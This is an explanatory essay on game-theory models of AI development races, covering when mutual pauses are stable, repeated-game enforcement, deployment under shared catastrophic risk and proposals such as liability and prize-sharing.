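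Country names also affected the results. In one situation, a robot in a personnel office receives an anonymous complaint about a manager. When the prompt set the case in India, Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote a game with 8 states, in which punishment could follow two steps after the evidence. With the label "USA (Native American)", it wrote a chain of 16 states. Each version ran only once, and the models often gave different answers to identical prompts, so the label may not explain the whole difference. Still, AI scenarios contain many country names, and it would be easy to repeat a translation with neutral names, such as Leader and Rival, and compare the trees.

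### What the text leaves open

All five language models diverged from the reference on the same games, so Djaffal and colleagues suspect that the hard part is choosing how to represent a situation as a game. Their format doesn't even include payoffs, which are usually the most disputed part of a game about AI.

Most of these tests measure whether a model can recover a game that a short description already implies. The text of Nuclear Crisis names both countries, lists their options, specifies what B doesn't know, and describes every ending as a small or large gain or loss, so a careful reader has little left to decide. The treaty story is about as short but leaves more open, such as whether Rival would rather strike or live under Leader's domination. A model with a perfect score on all 18 of Deng and colleagues' games would still have to make up those payoffs, and there is no answer key to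 check them against.

*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (Jansen and Pehlke, 2025) left these choices to language models in a study of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Models playing the two sides proposed one to three actions at each turn, for at most four turns, and a neutral evaluator model then assigned payoffs to each ending. A program worked backwards from the endings to find each side's best moves. In 56 of 60 runs, these moves led to de-escalation, as in the real crisis.

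The moves along the way matched history much less well. Another language model labelled each move as escalating, signalling, de-escalating or waiting. The first move had the same label as the historical one in about half the runs. In the runs with four moves, the third move matched in 35 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from picking labels at random. Even the peaceful ending is weak evidence that the payoffs were right, because the language model's training data includes how the crisis ended, and the model may produce options and payoffs that lead there. A scenario set in 2028 has no known ending, but the training data may include many other people's scenarios about the same years, which could influence the model's output in a similar way.

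Without a right answer to check against, an analyst can compare several attempts. If different models, each asked several times, keep adding an option that the analyst missed, it probably belongs in the tree. Agreement on a payoff is weaker evidence, because the models learned from much of the same text and may share its assumptions. Disagreement about a payoff is more useful. If half of the trees have Rival preferring a strike to domination and half have the reverse, the analyst knows which payoff most needs evidence from outside the story.

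## Nash equilibrium: when a mutual pause survives a one-shot race

When two rivals in a scenario both hold back from dangerous AI development, the pause is a Nash equilibrium if neither would gain by racing alone. Several models of AI races differ on whether this holds, mostly because the modellers make different assumptions about how much a racer can win and how much danger it creates. In all of these models, each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice.

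### The first model of an AI race

Formal work on the subject began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI works with probability 0.8 and causes a disaster with probability 0.2.

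A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose n teams all choose full safety, and none of them knows any team's capability, even its own. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation at the time, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.) One team considers lowering its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth e more than watching a rival win, so the team gains εe/µ. But it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and if it wins it now faces a disaster with probability ε, which costs it ε/n. Cutting corners doesn't pay as long as

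µ ≥ e × n

For two teams with maximum enmity, full safety is an equilibrium only if µ is at least 2, meaning that differences in capability can move a team's score at least twice as far as dropping every precaution would. If µ is 1, both teams settle at a safety level of 0.5, and the winner causes a disaster half the time.

Surprisingly, giving the teams more information can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with maximum enmity and µ at 2, the formulas give a risk of zero when no team knows any team's capability, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak will rarely win, so it expects little harm from its own AI and takes more risks. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

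More information can raise or lower the risk. With e and µ both at 0.5, the risk is 50 per cent if teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, 78 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 67 per cent if they know everyone's. So in a scenario it can matter a great deal whether spies discover how close the race is, because two governments might have good reason to be careful before the discovery but not after it.

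### A shared cost and a private prize

A simpler model, with two countries and two choices, comes from researchers at Rand. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), each country picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The outcome depends on four numbers:

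- A is the payoff for the country that gets AGI first.
- B is the payoff for the other country.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating one. It is below 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

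If both countries keep to the baseline, each can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If one of them accelerates alone, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from breaking ranks:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

Restraint is stable when c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B). Here, 0.5 − x is how much acceleration improves a country's chances, and A − B is the first-mover advantage.

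Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent. Winning is worth 8 more than losing, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 1.6. If c is 1, the country gains more than it loses by accelerating.

| c = 1: prisoner's dilemma | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
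| Country 1: accelerated | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

If c is 2, a country that accelerates alone gets 5.6 instead of 6.

| c = 2: assurance game | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 6, 6 | 2.4, 5.6 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 5.6, 2.4 | 4, 4 |

In both tables, a country whose rival accelerates does better by accelerating too. This stays true however large c is, because once the rival has accelerated, the country incurs c either way, and holding back only reduces its chance of coming first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which is about when to deploy a system rather than whether to race, has a similar result: the size of the loss from a disaster doesn't affect the threshold for deployment, because waiting doesn't make the disaster less likely.

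A larger c reduces how much confidence each country needs in the other. With these numbers, a country should keep to the baseline if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is at least 1.6/c. That threshold is 80 per cent when c is 2 and 10 per cent when c is 16.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Suppose country 1 believes c is 1, country 2 believes it is 2, and each knows what the other believes. Country 1 will accelerate whatever country 2 does. Country 2 would prefer mutual restraint, but it expects country 1 to accelerate, so it accelerates too. One optimistic government is therefore enough to start the race, and a scenario in which only one government comes to fear AI doesn't yet explain a pause.

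Two other assumptions matter. One is that a second accelerating country adds no danger. If it lowered both countries' payoffs by more than a further 1.6, each country would rather hold back when its rival raced. The game would then be Chicken if c were 1 and Harmony if c were 2. The other is that coming first is better than coming second. Abraham and colleagues think a second-mover advantage is plausible, because a latecomer can benefit from the first developer's work. If B were larger than A, speeding up would only make a country more likely to get the worse prize, so each would keep to the baseline whatever the other did.

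### A leader and a laggard

The two countries in the Rand model are equals, but Roussel and colleagues let one be ahead and ask how bad loss of control must be before each would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. They measure this harm, C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing.

The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. The 15 per cent is the modellers' own estimate, based partly on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes of this kind. Racing is also faster, and the boost from this is k = (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The same shortcut therefore helps more when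 σ is small. With σ at 0.1, k is 1.5, and racing against an equal rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

Each state has two thresholds. Above the first, it would rather pause if its rival pauses:

C = W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−k)) × (chance of losing) − 1

Above the second, it would pause even if its rival raced:

C = sW/(1 − s) × (exp(k) − 1) × (chance of losing) − 1

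Here exp(k) is the number 2.718 raised to the power k, and the chance of losing is the state's chance when both make the same choice. For equal states with W at 1, the first threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. The second is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9. So there are three ranges:

- If C is below 1.6, both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to. This world, Trust, is an assurance game.
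- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. This is Safe Harmony.

These numbers are easier to judge as a choice between certain defeat by a rival and a gamble that ends in either a safe win or loss of control. With C at 1.6, a state would take the gamble if the chance of losing control were below about 39 per cent; with C at 8.9, that threshold falls to about 10 per cent. A government that would take a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe rather than come second belongs in the first range, and no treaty without penalties would keep it from racing.

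The fourth world, Subversion, appears only when one state is well ahead. At a capability gap of 0.2 in the model, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both pause. If C is below about 1.4, both race. If it is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, but the laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Above 3.6, the laggard also prefers to pause, and the joint pause is the only equilibrium. The state behind is more likely to break a pause here, although most stories about a treaty focus on whether the leader will give up its lead.

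A smaller prize makes pausing easier. With equal states and W at 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that cuts corners is less sure of overtaking its rival. This fits the 2013 result that knowing more can make a race more dangerous, though the uncertainty there was about the teams' capabilities.

Roussel and colleagues say that they depart from the 2013 model by letting C be greater than 1, but this only changes the scale. If we rescale their payoffs so that a safe win is worth 1 and catastrophe 0, as in the older model, enmity is W/(1 + C). A state with W at 1 and C at 9 has an enmity of 0.1. The new model does add a plain choice between pausing and racing, which creates the Trust and Subversion worlds.

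They also argue that C is rising, or at least that people think it is. They cite open letters, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. This is decent evidence of the direction, but much weaker evidence about whether C has passed 1.6 for any government, since a president can found a safety institute and still be willing to gamble heavily to avoid defeat. Two of the seven researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence.

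The same three ranges appear in the quite different model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Against a safe rival, a developer who is always unsafe has an expected payoff of 121.6 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 59 for staying safe too. Mutual safety becomes stable once the maximum risk reaches about 52 per cent. Mutual recklessness remains stable until about 92 per cent, because a developer who stays safe against an unsafe rival gets only 5.4. These thresholds are very high because an unsafe developer loses only its own winnings in a disaster, and the payoffs don't include harm to anyone else.

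### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, argues for the claim in its title and quotes at length two writers who expect any pause to fail.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a safety treaty "seems fanciful". He thinks leaders who understand AGI well enough to fear it will also be tempted to race for it, because they will see that economic and military dominance is at stake and that falling a few months behind could mean being left behind permanently. He also thinks any arms control equilibrium would be extremely unstable in a tight race, because "breakout" is too easy. Either side could rush to superintelligence and gain a decisive lead, and each would fear that the other will.

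Hunter Ash, who calls himself about as far from an AI safety advocate as possible, argued in 2026 that the comparison between AGI and nuclear weapons fails. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and it can retaliate if another country strikes first. But on the safety advocates' own view, he says, building AGI and using it are the same act. A country that kept its promise to pause would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival built a controllable system in secret. He concludes that the winner takes all, that no pause is available, and that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

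In the Rand model, easy breakout means that x is close to 0, and winner-takes-all means that B is also close to 0. With A still at 10, x at 0.05 and B at 0, the cost needed for stable restraint rises from 1.6 to 4.5. Aschenbrenner and Ash are right that both conditions make a pause harder to sustain, but these conditions rule out a pause only if the danger is small enough.

Some formal models barely account for the danger of an AI disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma because strategic defeat is an immediate risk and misalignment a future one. It defines each side's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. Since this formula has no term for a disaster, slowing down can only hurt the side that does it. Both sides would prefer a joint pause only if ψ were above 1, meaning that each cared more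 about its rival's capability than its own. If ψ is below 1, both are more secure when both race, so the game is a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, between the United States and China, but its equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

The LessWrong post includes the danger and leaves the prize intact. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes, and both sides get 0. A side that builds alone wins W if it keeps control and loses D, for doom, if it doesn't. With p as the chance of doom, building alone is worth

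(1 − p)W − pD

This is negative when p is greater than W/(W + D), which makes the race an assurance game. The threshold is 50 per cent, close to Ash's figure, if doom is as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10 per cent if doom is 9 times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The post's author thinks 9 times is conservative, since doom means permanently losing control of the future and probably extinction. One commenter replied that W might be as large as D for a leader who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing.

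The payoff for losing the race doesn't appear in this threshold, because the threshold assumes the rival is certain not to build. In Ash's scenario the rival secretly does build, so his fear of losing matters a lot. Suppose W is 1, D is 9 and p is 20 per cent, so the joint pause is stable. If losing costs 1, a side should pause if it is at least 44 per cent confident that the other is pausing. If losing is as bad as doom, it should be at least 80 per cent confident. The post is right that the pause can be an equilibrium, but Ash has a good reason to demand strong evidence before relying on it.

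In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from their opponents' payoffs: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. They then list five routes to catastrophe, including misuse and preventive war, and note that solving the technical problem of alignment would remove only one of them. These risks lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

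They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, because a small lead may not bring dominance and a rival can steal the leading model or sabotage the project. A joint pause is then a weak Nash equilibrium, since a side that broke it would neither gain nor lose. Oddly, they subtract for the danger of losing control of AI only when both sides race. A country that races alone also runs that risk, and subtracting anything for it would have made restraint strictly better.

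Katzke and Futerman answer Aschenbrenner more directly. They accept his premise that superintelligence would bring decisive military power, but argue that this power makes the race more dangerous. A system that could defeat every other military and AI system would probably require a very sudden jump in ability, leaving its developers little time to learn how to control it. A nuclear-armed rival would also have a motive to attack before the system was finished. Even if all went well, the few people in charge of it would have the same decisive advantage over their own country. So p and D rise along with W, and the race is a problem of trust.

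That argument seems right about the direction, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They also claim that verification could be far from perfect, but whether that is true depends heavily on the payoffs. In their table, read in the order their argument requires, a state should hold back even if it is only 11 per cent confident that its rival will too. In their example, where America sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control, it would have to be 90 per cent confident. The thresholds differ because the table makes mutual restraint five times as valuable as racing alone, while the example treats a controlled American superintelligence as no better or worse than a world without one.

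They are more optimistic about verification than Ash, who thinks compliance would be nearly impossible to enforce. They argue that a superintelligence project would need huge datacentres, which other countries could see from outside without learning military secrets. They add that verification would be harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

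AI companies are obviously racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, calls pointing to this a fair response, but still holds that going fast is not clearly good even for selfish reasons. The companies' behaviour doesn't show which game they are in, because a race is an equilibrium of both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma. It would be more informative to know what a company or government would do if it were convinced that its rivals had stopped.

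### What the verdicts depend on

In all of these models, restraint is stable only if the danger is large enough compared with what a lone racer gains. Everyone except the most committed racers seems to accept that it could be. The modellers differ in what they count as restraint and in which assumption their results most depend on.

| Model | What restraint means | When joint restraint is stable | Assumption that matters most |
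|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, no information | Full safety, but a team still builds AI | µ ≥ e × n | How much cutting corners helps |
| Abraham and colleagues | A slower pace, but one country still gets AGI | c > (0.5 − x)(A − B) | One accelerating country creates all the danger |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal states | Full safety, but one state still wins | C above about 1.6 | How states compare catastrophe with defeat |
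| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Nobody builds | p > W/(W + D) | Doom is much worse than winning is good |
| Katzke and Futerman | Nobody builds | Building alone is worse than nobody building | The dangers grow with the prize |

The second column can change whether a government races or pauses. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a government that thinks defeat by its rival is as bad as human extinction has a W of 1 and a C of 0. It races, because even a joint pause leaves it with an even chance of defeat. In the LessWrong model, the same government can keep a joint pause, because nobody wins while the pause lasts. Someone checking a story about a treaty should therefore find out early whether the treaty stops superintelligence or only makes the race to it safer.

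Whether a state would pause alone depends on whether doing so makes anyone safer. In the Rand and LessWrong models it doesn't, so mutual racing is always an equilibrium unless doom is certain. In Roussel and colleagues' model, one of two equal states can cut the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent by pausing alone, because it may still win safely. If catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction is worth more to the state than the better chance of winning it would get by racing. The LessWrong author adds in the comments that if the loser's AI could also cause doom, a second racer would add danger, and at high enough risks both sides would pause without needing to trust each other.

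Real treaties may not fit neatly into either column. A government may sign a pause but expect it to end in five years, and expect somebody to build superintelligence then. It has to compare its chances in a race now with its chances in a race later. A state that expects to fall behind during the pause has more reason to break it.

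## How timing and repetition change the answer

Suppose a scenario says only that states A and B paused, and both have the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma: 3 each if both pause, 2 each if both race, and 4 for the racer and 1 for the other if only one races. If they choose once, without seeing each other's choice, the story fails. If they choose again every year and can see what the other did the year before, it can pass. If B has already started racing and will not stop, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing, so it races, even if it would have preferred a joint pause.

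When moves are visible, their order can matter too. In the assurance game, a joint race is stable when neither state sees the other's choice. But if A pauses first and B sees it, B does better by pausing as well (4 against 3), so A can safely go first. In Chicken, going first helps a state that wants to race, because the other then does better by pausing than by racing too (2 against 1). In the prisoner's dilemma, going first doesn't help, because B would respond to a pause by racing. So if a government in a scenario ends the race by publicly pausing first, the author is assuming that its rival would rather join a pause than exploit it.

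### When the same choice comes round again

In a *repeated game*, the players face the same table in every round, and their strategies can depend on what happened earlier. Under the *grim trigger* strategy, a state pauses until the other side races, then races for ever. If both states use it, a state that breaks the pause gains 1 this year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). With the discount factor δ from Greif's model of Genoa, those later losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) today. The joint pause is therefore stable if δ is at least 0.5, but a government that cares less than half as much about next year as about this year will break it.

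The threat works only if there is always likely to be another round. Suppose both states know that the game lasts exactly ten years. In the tenth year, both race because there is no later round in which to punish them. Since they will race in the tenth year whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth either, and so on back to the first. This reasoning from the last round to the first is called *backward induction*, and here it shows that the only equilibrium is for both states to race every year.

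When there is no known last round, the *folk theorem* applies. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any average payoffs that are possible in the game, provided each player gets more than it could if the others all played to minimize its payoff. Abraham and colleagues cite a 1986 version by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin.

In the pause table, a state can guarantee itself an average of 2 a year by always racing. A joint pause gives each state 3, so it can be an equilibrium. Both states could also pause for two years and let A race alone every third year, which gives A an average of 3.33 and B 2.33. This can be an equilibrium too, because B accepts the third year to avoid starting a permanent race, which would give it only 2. A permanent race from the start is also an equilibrium.

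Almost any story about two patient governments will pass a repeated-game test, so how the governments punish violations matters more than whether the story passes. Under grim trigger, one reported violation ends cooperation permanently, even if the report is wrong. If inspectors wrongly report a violation in 5 per cent of years, a pause enforced this way has only about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

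### A game that can end in any round

A state can punish a violation next year only if it still has the power to do so, and it may lose that power if the violator uses the extra year to build AGI. Abraham and colleagues therefore extend their one-shot model to a race in which AGI could arrive in any round and end the game.

As before, A and B are the payoffs for coming first and second, c is the shared cost of acceleration, and x is a baseline country's chance of beating an accelerating one. The new variable p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. When it doesn't, both countries earn an interim return from ordinary progress in AI. This return is C each if both keep to the baseline, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone.

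Suppose to begin with that each country fixes its pace until AGI arrives, so neither can react to the other. Keeping to the baseline together is stable when

(1 − p)/p × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

The large bracket is the gain from accelerating alone in the one-shot game. The fraction in front of it shrinks as AGI gets further away, because the interim returns then make up more of the total. The right-hand side is what a country gives up in each round by accelerating alone. It will often be negative, since a country that moves faster may well earn more along the way.

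If both countries can react, and both use grim trigger, the condition becomes

c + p/(1 − p) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left-hand side is what a violator loses. The violator will bear c whenever AGI arrives, because both countries accelerate from now on. It also loses C − D in each round before AGI arrives, and the expected number of those rounds is p/(1 − p). The right-hand side is what the violator gains from one round of accelerating alone. Its better chance of winning only helps if AGI arrives in that round, which has probability 1 − p. If AGI doesn't arrive, the violator still earns F instead of D once.

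This example uses the numbers that gave a prisoner's dilemma in the one-shot version: A is 10, B is 2, x is 0.3 and c is 1. AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in each round, so p is 0.8 and the countries can expect four rounds without it. The interim return is 1 if both keep to the baseline, 0.5 if both accelerate, and 2 for a country that accelerates alone. The left-hand side is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3, which is more than the right-hand side of 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.52, so restraint is stable.

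| If country 1 accelerates, country 2 … | Country 1 keeps to the baseline | Country 1 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| stays at the baseline until AGI arrives | 10 | 14.6 |
| accelerates from the next round | 10 | 8.52 |

The prize and the danger are the same in both rows. Only country 2's reaction differs, and that reverses country 1's choice.

Country 2 also has to notice. Abraham and colleagues point out that punishment can't work if a country has no way of detecting that its rival is cheating. A simple extension of their model shows how much delay a pause can survive. Leave out the interim returns, and let country 2 take k rounds to discover the violation. Country 1's head start then pays off if AGI arrives within those k rounds, so restraint is stable when

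c > (1 − pᵏ)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

With p still at 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.32 if country 2 notices after one round, compared with 1.6 in the one-shot game. It rises to 0.94 after four rounds and 1.08 after five. If c is 1, the pause can hold if inspectors take four rounds to find a secret project, but not if they take five.

The interim returns can also work against a pause. When AGI is very remote, the condition reduces to whether C is greater than D, that is, whether the countries earn more in the meantime by going slowly together than by racing together. The Rand researchers don't say which is larger. C could be larger if racing leads to wasted money and minor accidents, but racing could also bring better products sooner. If that makes D larger, every extra round before AGI makes the pause harder to keep. In the example, raising D from 0.5 to 1.5 cuts the left-hand side from 3 to −1.

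With the original numbers, restraint is stable only while the chance of AGI in each round is below about 48 per cent. Abraham and colleagues keep this chance fixed and list that as a limitation, since accumulating research could raise it from round to round. If both countries can foresee the date when it passes the threshold for good, the pause fails for the same reason as in the ten-year game. They will race on that date anyway, so the threat of a race no longer deters anyone in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the present. A pause is safer if nobody knows when AGI will be close, or if c is large enough to make restraint stable even in a single round.

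### When the rival will deploy anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a May 2026 draft by the finance scholar David Tan, starts later in the story. Two states are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy AGI or let the other do it first. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, S the share of its value that goes to the state that comes second, and I the cost of deployment. If the AGI isn't safe, both states suffer ruin, at a cost of R each. The payoffs are then

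- Deploy first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)R − I
- Let the rival deploy: SπV − (1 − π)R

The term (1 − π)R appears in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

For example, suppose the risk of ruin is 20 per cent, a safe win is worth 10, the loser gets nothing, and deployment is free. If the loss from ruin, R, is 100, the expected payoff is 8 − 20 = −12 for deploying and −20 for waiting. If R is 1,000, the payoffs are −192 and −200. Deploying is better by 8 however bad ruin is, because the rival will take the same gamble anyway.

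A state may therefore deploy an AGI that it expects to make it worse off. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the *suicide region*. If deployment costs 1 and the other numbers stay the same, the lowest values of V at which deployment makes sense are as follows:

| Cost of ruin (R) | To get ahead of a rival | To expect a gain | For the two states together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
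| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 251.25 | 501.25 |

The suicide region lies between the second and third columns, and it grows with R. The values in the last column are higher still because ruin harms both states, but each counts only its own loss. Tan places today's race between the United States and China in the suicide region as an illustration, not a measurement.

A larger R can even speed up the race if each state thinks its own AGI would be safer. Suppose a state believes its AGI has a 20 per cent risk of ruin and its rival's has 30 per cent. If R is 100, deploying first is now better by 18 instead of 8, and if R is 1,000, it is better by 108. Tan calls the extra amount the saviour premium, and cites as an example Elon Musk founding the AI company xAI as a corrective to rivals he saw as misaligned. But if the state put its rival's risk at only 10 per cent, it would prefer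 to let the rival go first when R is 100.

### If waiting can change what the rival does

The cancellation effect depends on the rival deploying regardless of what this state does. Suppose the rival would hold back if this state did, and that mutual restraint is worth 6 to each side. Deploying still has an expected payoff of 8 − 0.2R, but holding back is now worth 6 instead of −0.2R. Restraint is therefore better when R is above 10, meaning that ruin is worse than a safe win is good. If R is 100, deploying is worth −12 and restraint is worth 6.

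Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let h be the chance that the rival deploys even if this state waits. Deploying is then better only if

8 > (1 − h)(6 + 0.2R)

If R is 100, the state should wait unless it is at least 69 per cent sure that its rival will deploy anyway. If R is 1,000, that threshold rises to 96 per cent. So the size of the ruin matters unless h is 1.

Having more rivals raises h. Tan notes that the cancellation holds with any number of players, and a large number arguably makes it more realistic. If six other developers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of deploying regardless, the chance that at least one does is 74 per cent. With R at 100, that makes deploying first the better choice, even though each rival alone would probably have waited. A treaty between two governments doesn't solve this unless they can also restrain everyone else.

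Waiting can be worthwhile even if the rival is certain to deploy eventually. In Tan's model, more time for safety research makes AGI safer, but he compares the two payoffs at a single moment, with the same risk in both. Suppose one year of research gives a 39 per cent chance of a safe AGI and three years give 78 per cent, as his formula implies if safety research works at a rate of 0.5 a year. If A deploys after one year, with V at 10 and R at 100, its expected payoff is about −57. If A drops out and B feels secure enough to take three years, A's expected payoff is about −22, so A does better by dropping out. B might not actually slow down, but a scenario could easily make it do so.

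Tan makes a similar point about monitoring. If inspections show that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leading state can wait until it expects a gain. But if they show that a rival is about to succeed, the state behind may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. The same inspections could therefore keep a pause stable for years and then trigger a rush to deploy.

He also predicts that a "warning shot", meaning a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race by itself, because a higher R does not change the comparison. That follows if the rival will deploy anyway. But if mutual restraint is possible, with a payoff of 6, an accident that led both governments to raise R from 5 to 30 would cut the payoff for deploying alone from 7 to 2 and make restraint stable.

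Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (November 2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. They and Tan could both be right about different moments, although their conclusions sound like opposites. Tan draws this distinction between his paper and the Rand model. Countries in the Rand model can still choose whether to start racing, while in Tan's paper the race is under way and the rival's acceleration is the default.

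### Is nuclear deterrence different?

Fear of nuclear war is supposed to have kept the peace between nuclear powers, so Tan asks why fear of AGI wouldn't do the same. In his nuclear comparison, a state that doesn't strike first survives, with a payoff of 0. The cost of war counts only against striking. If π is now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, V the value of doing so and R the cost of retaliation, striking makes sense only when V is above

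(I + (1 − π)R)/π

This rises with R, and without limit as π approaches 0, where the enemy is certain to be able to retaliate. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise warns against relying on deterrence to stop an AGI race. It argues that building more chips and bigger models in a winner-takes-all game only makes the crash come sooner.

The nuclear formula is the same one that gave the "expect a gain" column in the AGI table, but the letters have new meanings. The only change is what happens if the state waits. Tan's nuclear power expects peace, while his AGI developer expects its rival to deploy.

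The nuclear payoffs in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* show how much a side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. If neither side strikes, both get 0. A side that strikes first gets −2, because the other retaliates. If the other side is going to strike, holding back gives −5 and striking gives −4, since a strike may destroy some of the enemy's weapons. This is an assurance game, so even a nuclear power will strike if it is sure that its enemy is about to.

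The same post models the earlier decision whether to build the weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. Building costs 1 and lets a country take 2 from an unarmed opponent, so a country that builds alone gains 1 and its opponent loses 2, while each loses 1 if both build. The two countries therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when they decide whether to build the weapons and an assurance game when they decide whether to fire them.

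As Hunter Ash pointed out, the two technologies still differ in that a country without AGI can't answer a rival's AGI with its own. Anyone who wants to use deterrence in an AGI story has to find some other threat and show that the country would carry it out.

### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan thinks voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs as they are, so he proposes two changes to the payoffs. One is liability, under which a developer would deposit money before deployment and lose it if it deployed an AGI without independent safety certification. This cost falls only on the state that deploys, so it doesn't cancel. To remove the suicide region when the winner takes everything, the deposit has to be twice R, the cost of ruin to one state, or 200 if R is 100.

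That result treats the deposit as lost only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. Under the rule Tan describes, a developer that skips certification loses the deposit whether or not the AGI is safe, so a deposit of 40 would be enough at a 20 per cent risk. But Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral on the scale of a global catastrophe, and thinks liability is suited to disasters that people would survive. His players are also sovereign states, and it's hard to see who would hold a superpower's deposit.

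The other change is prize-sharing, through a "windfall clause" that gives the loser part of what the winner earns. An equal split would remove any reason to be first. If the loss from ruin (R) is 100, deployment costs 1 and the risk is 20 per cent, Tan's formula for the smallest sufficient share gives 49 per cent, which is hardly easier to negotiate than half. The share can be much smaller if mutual restraint is also possible. If restraint is worth 6 and deployment is free, giving the loser a quarter reduces the payoff for deploying alone to 6 − 0.2R, which is below 6 whenever R is positive. Either way, there is a commitment problem, because the loser has to trust the winner to pay after the winner has gained decisive power.

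### Adding one complication at a time

Root's June 2026 paper for Rand makes the effect of such assumptions easier to see because it builds one model in stages. It starts with the one-shot game that ends in mutual sabotage, even though mutual cooperation would produce the highest economic growth.

| Addition | Effect |
|---|---|
| Destabilising "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs | Stronger incentives to compete, less stability |
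| Repeated rounds | Stronger incentives to compete, less stability |
| Preemptive strikes | Stronger incentives to compete, less stability |
| Risks that accumulate, from misuse, misalignment and proliferation | Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible |

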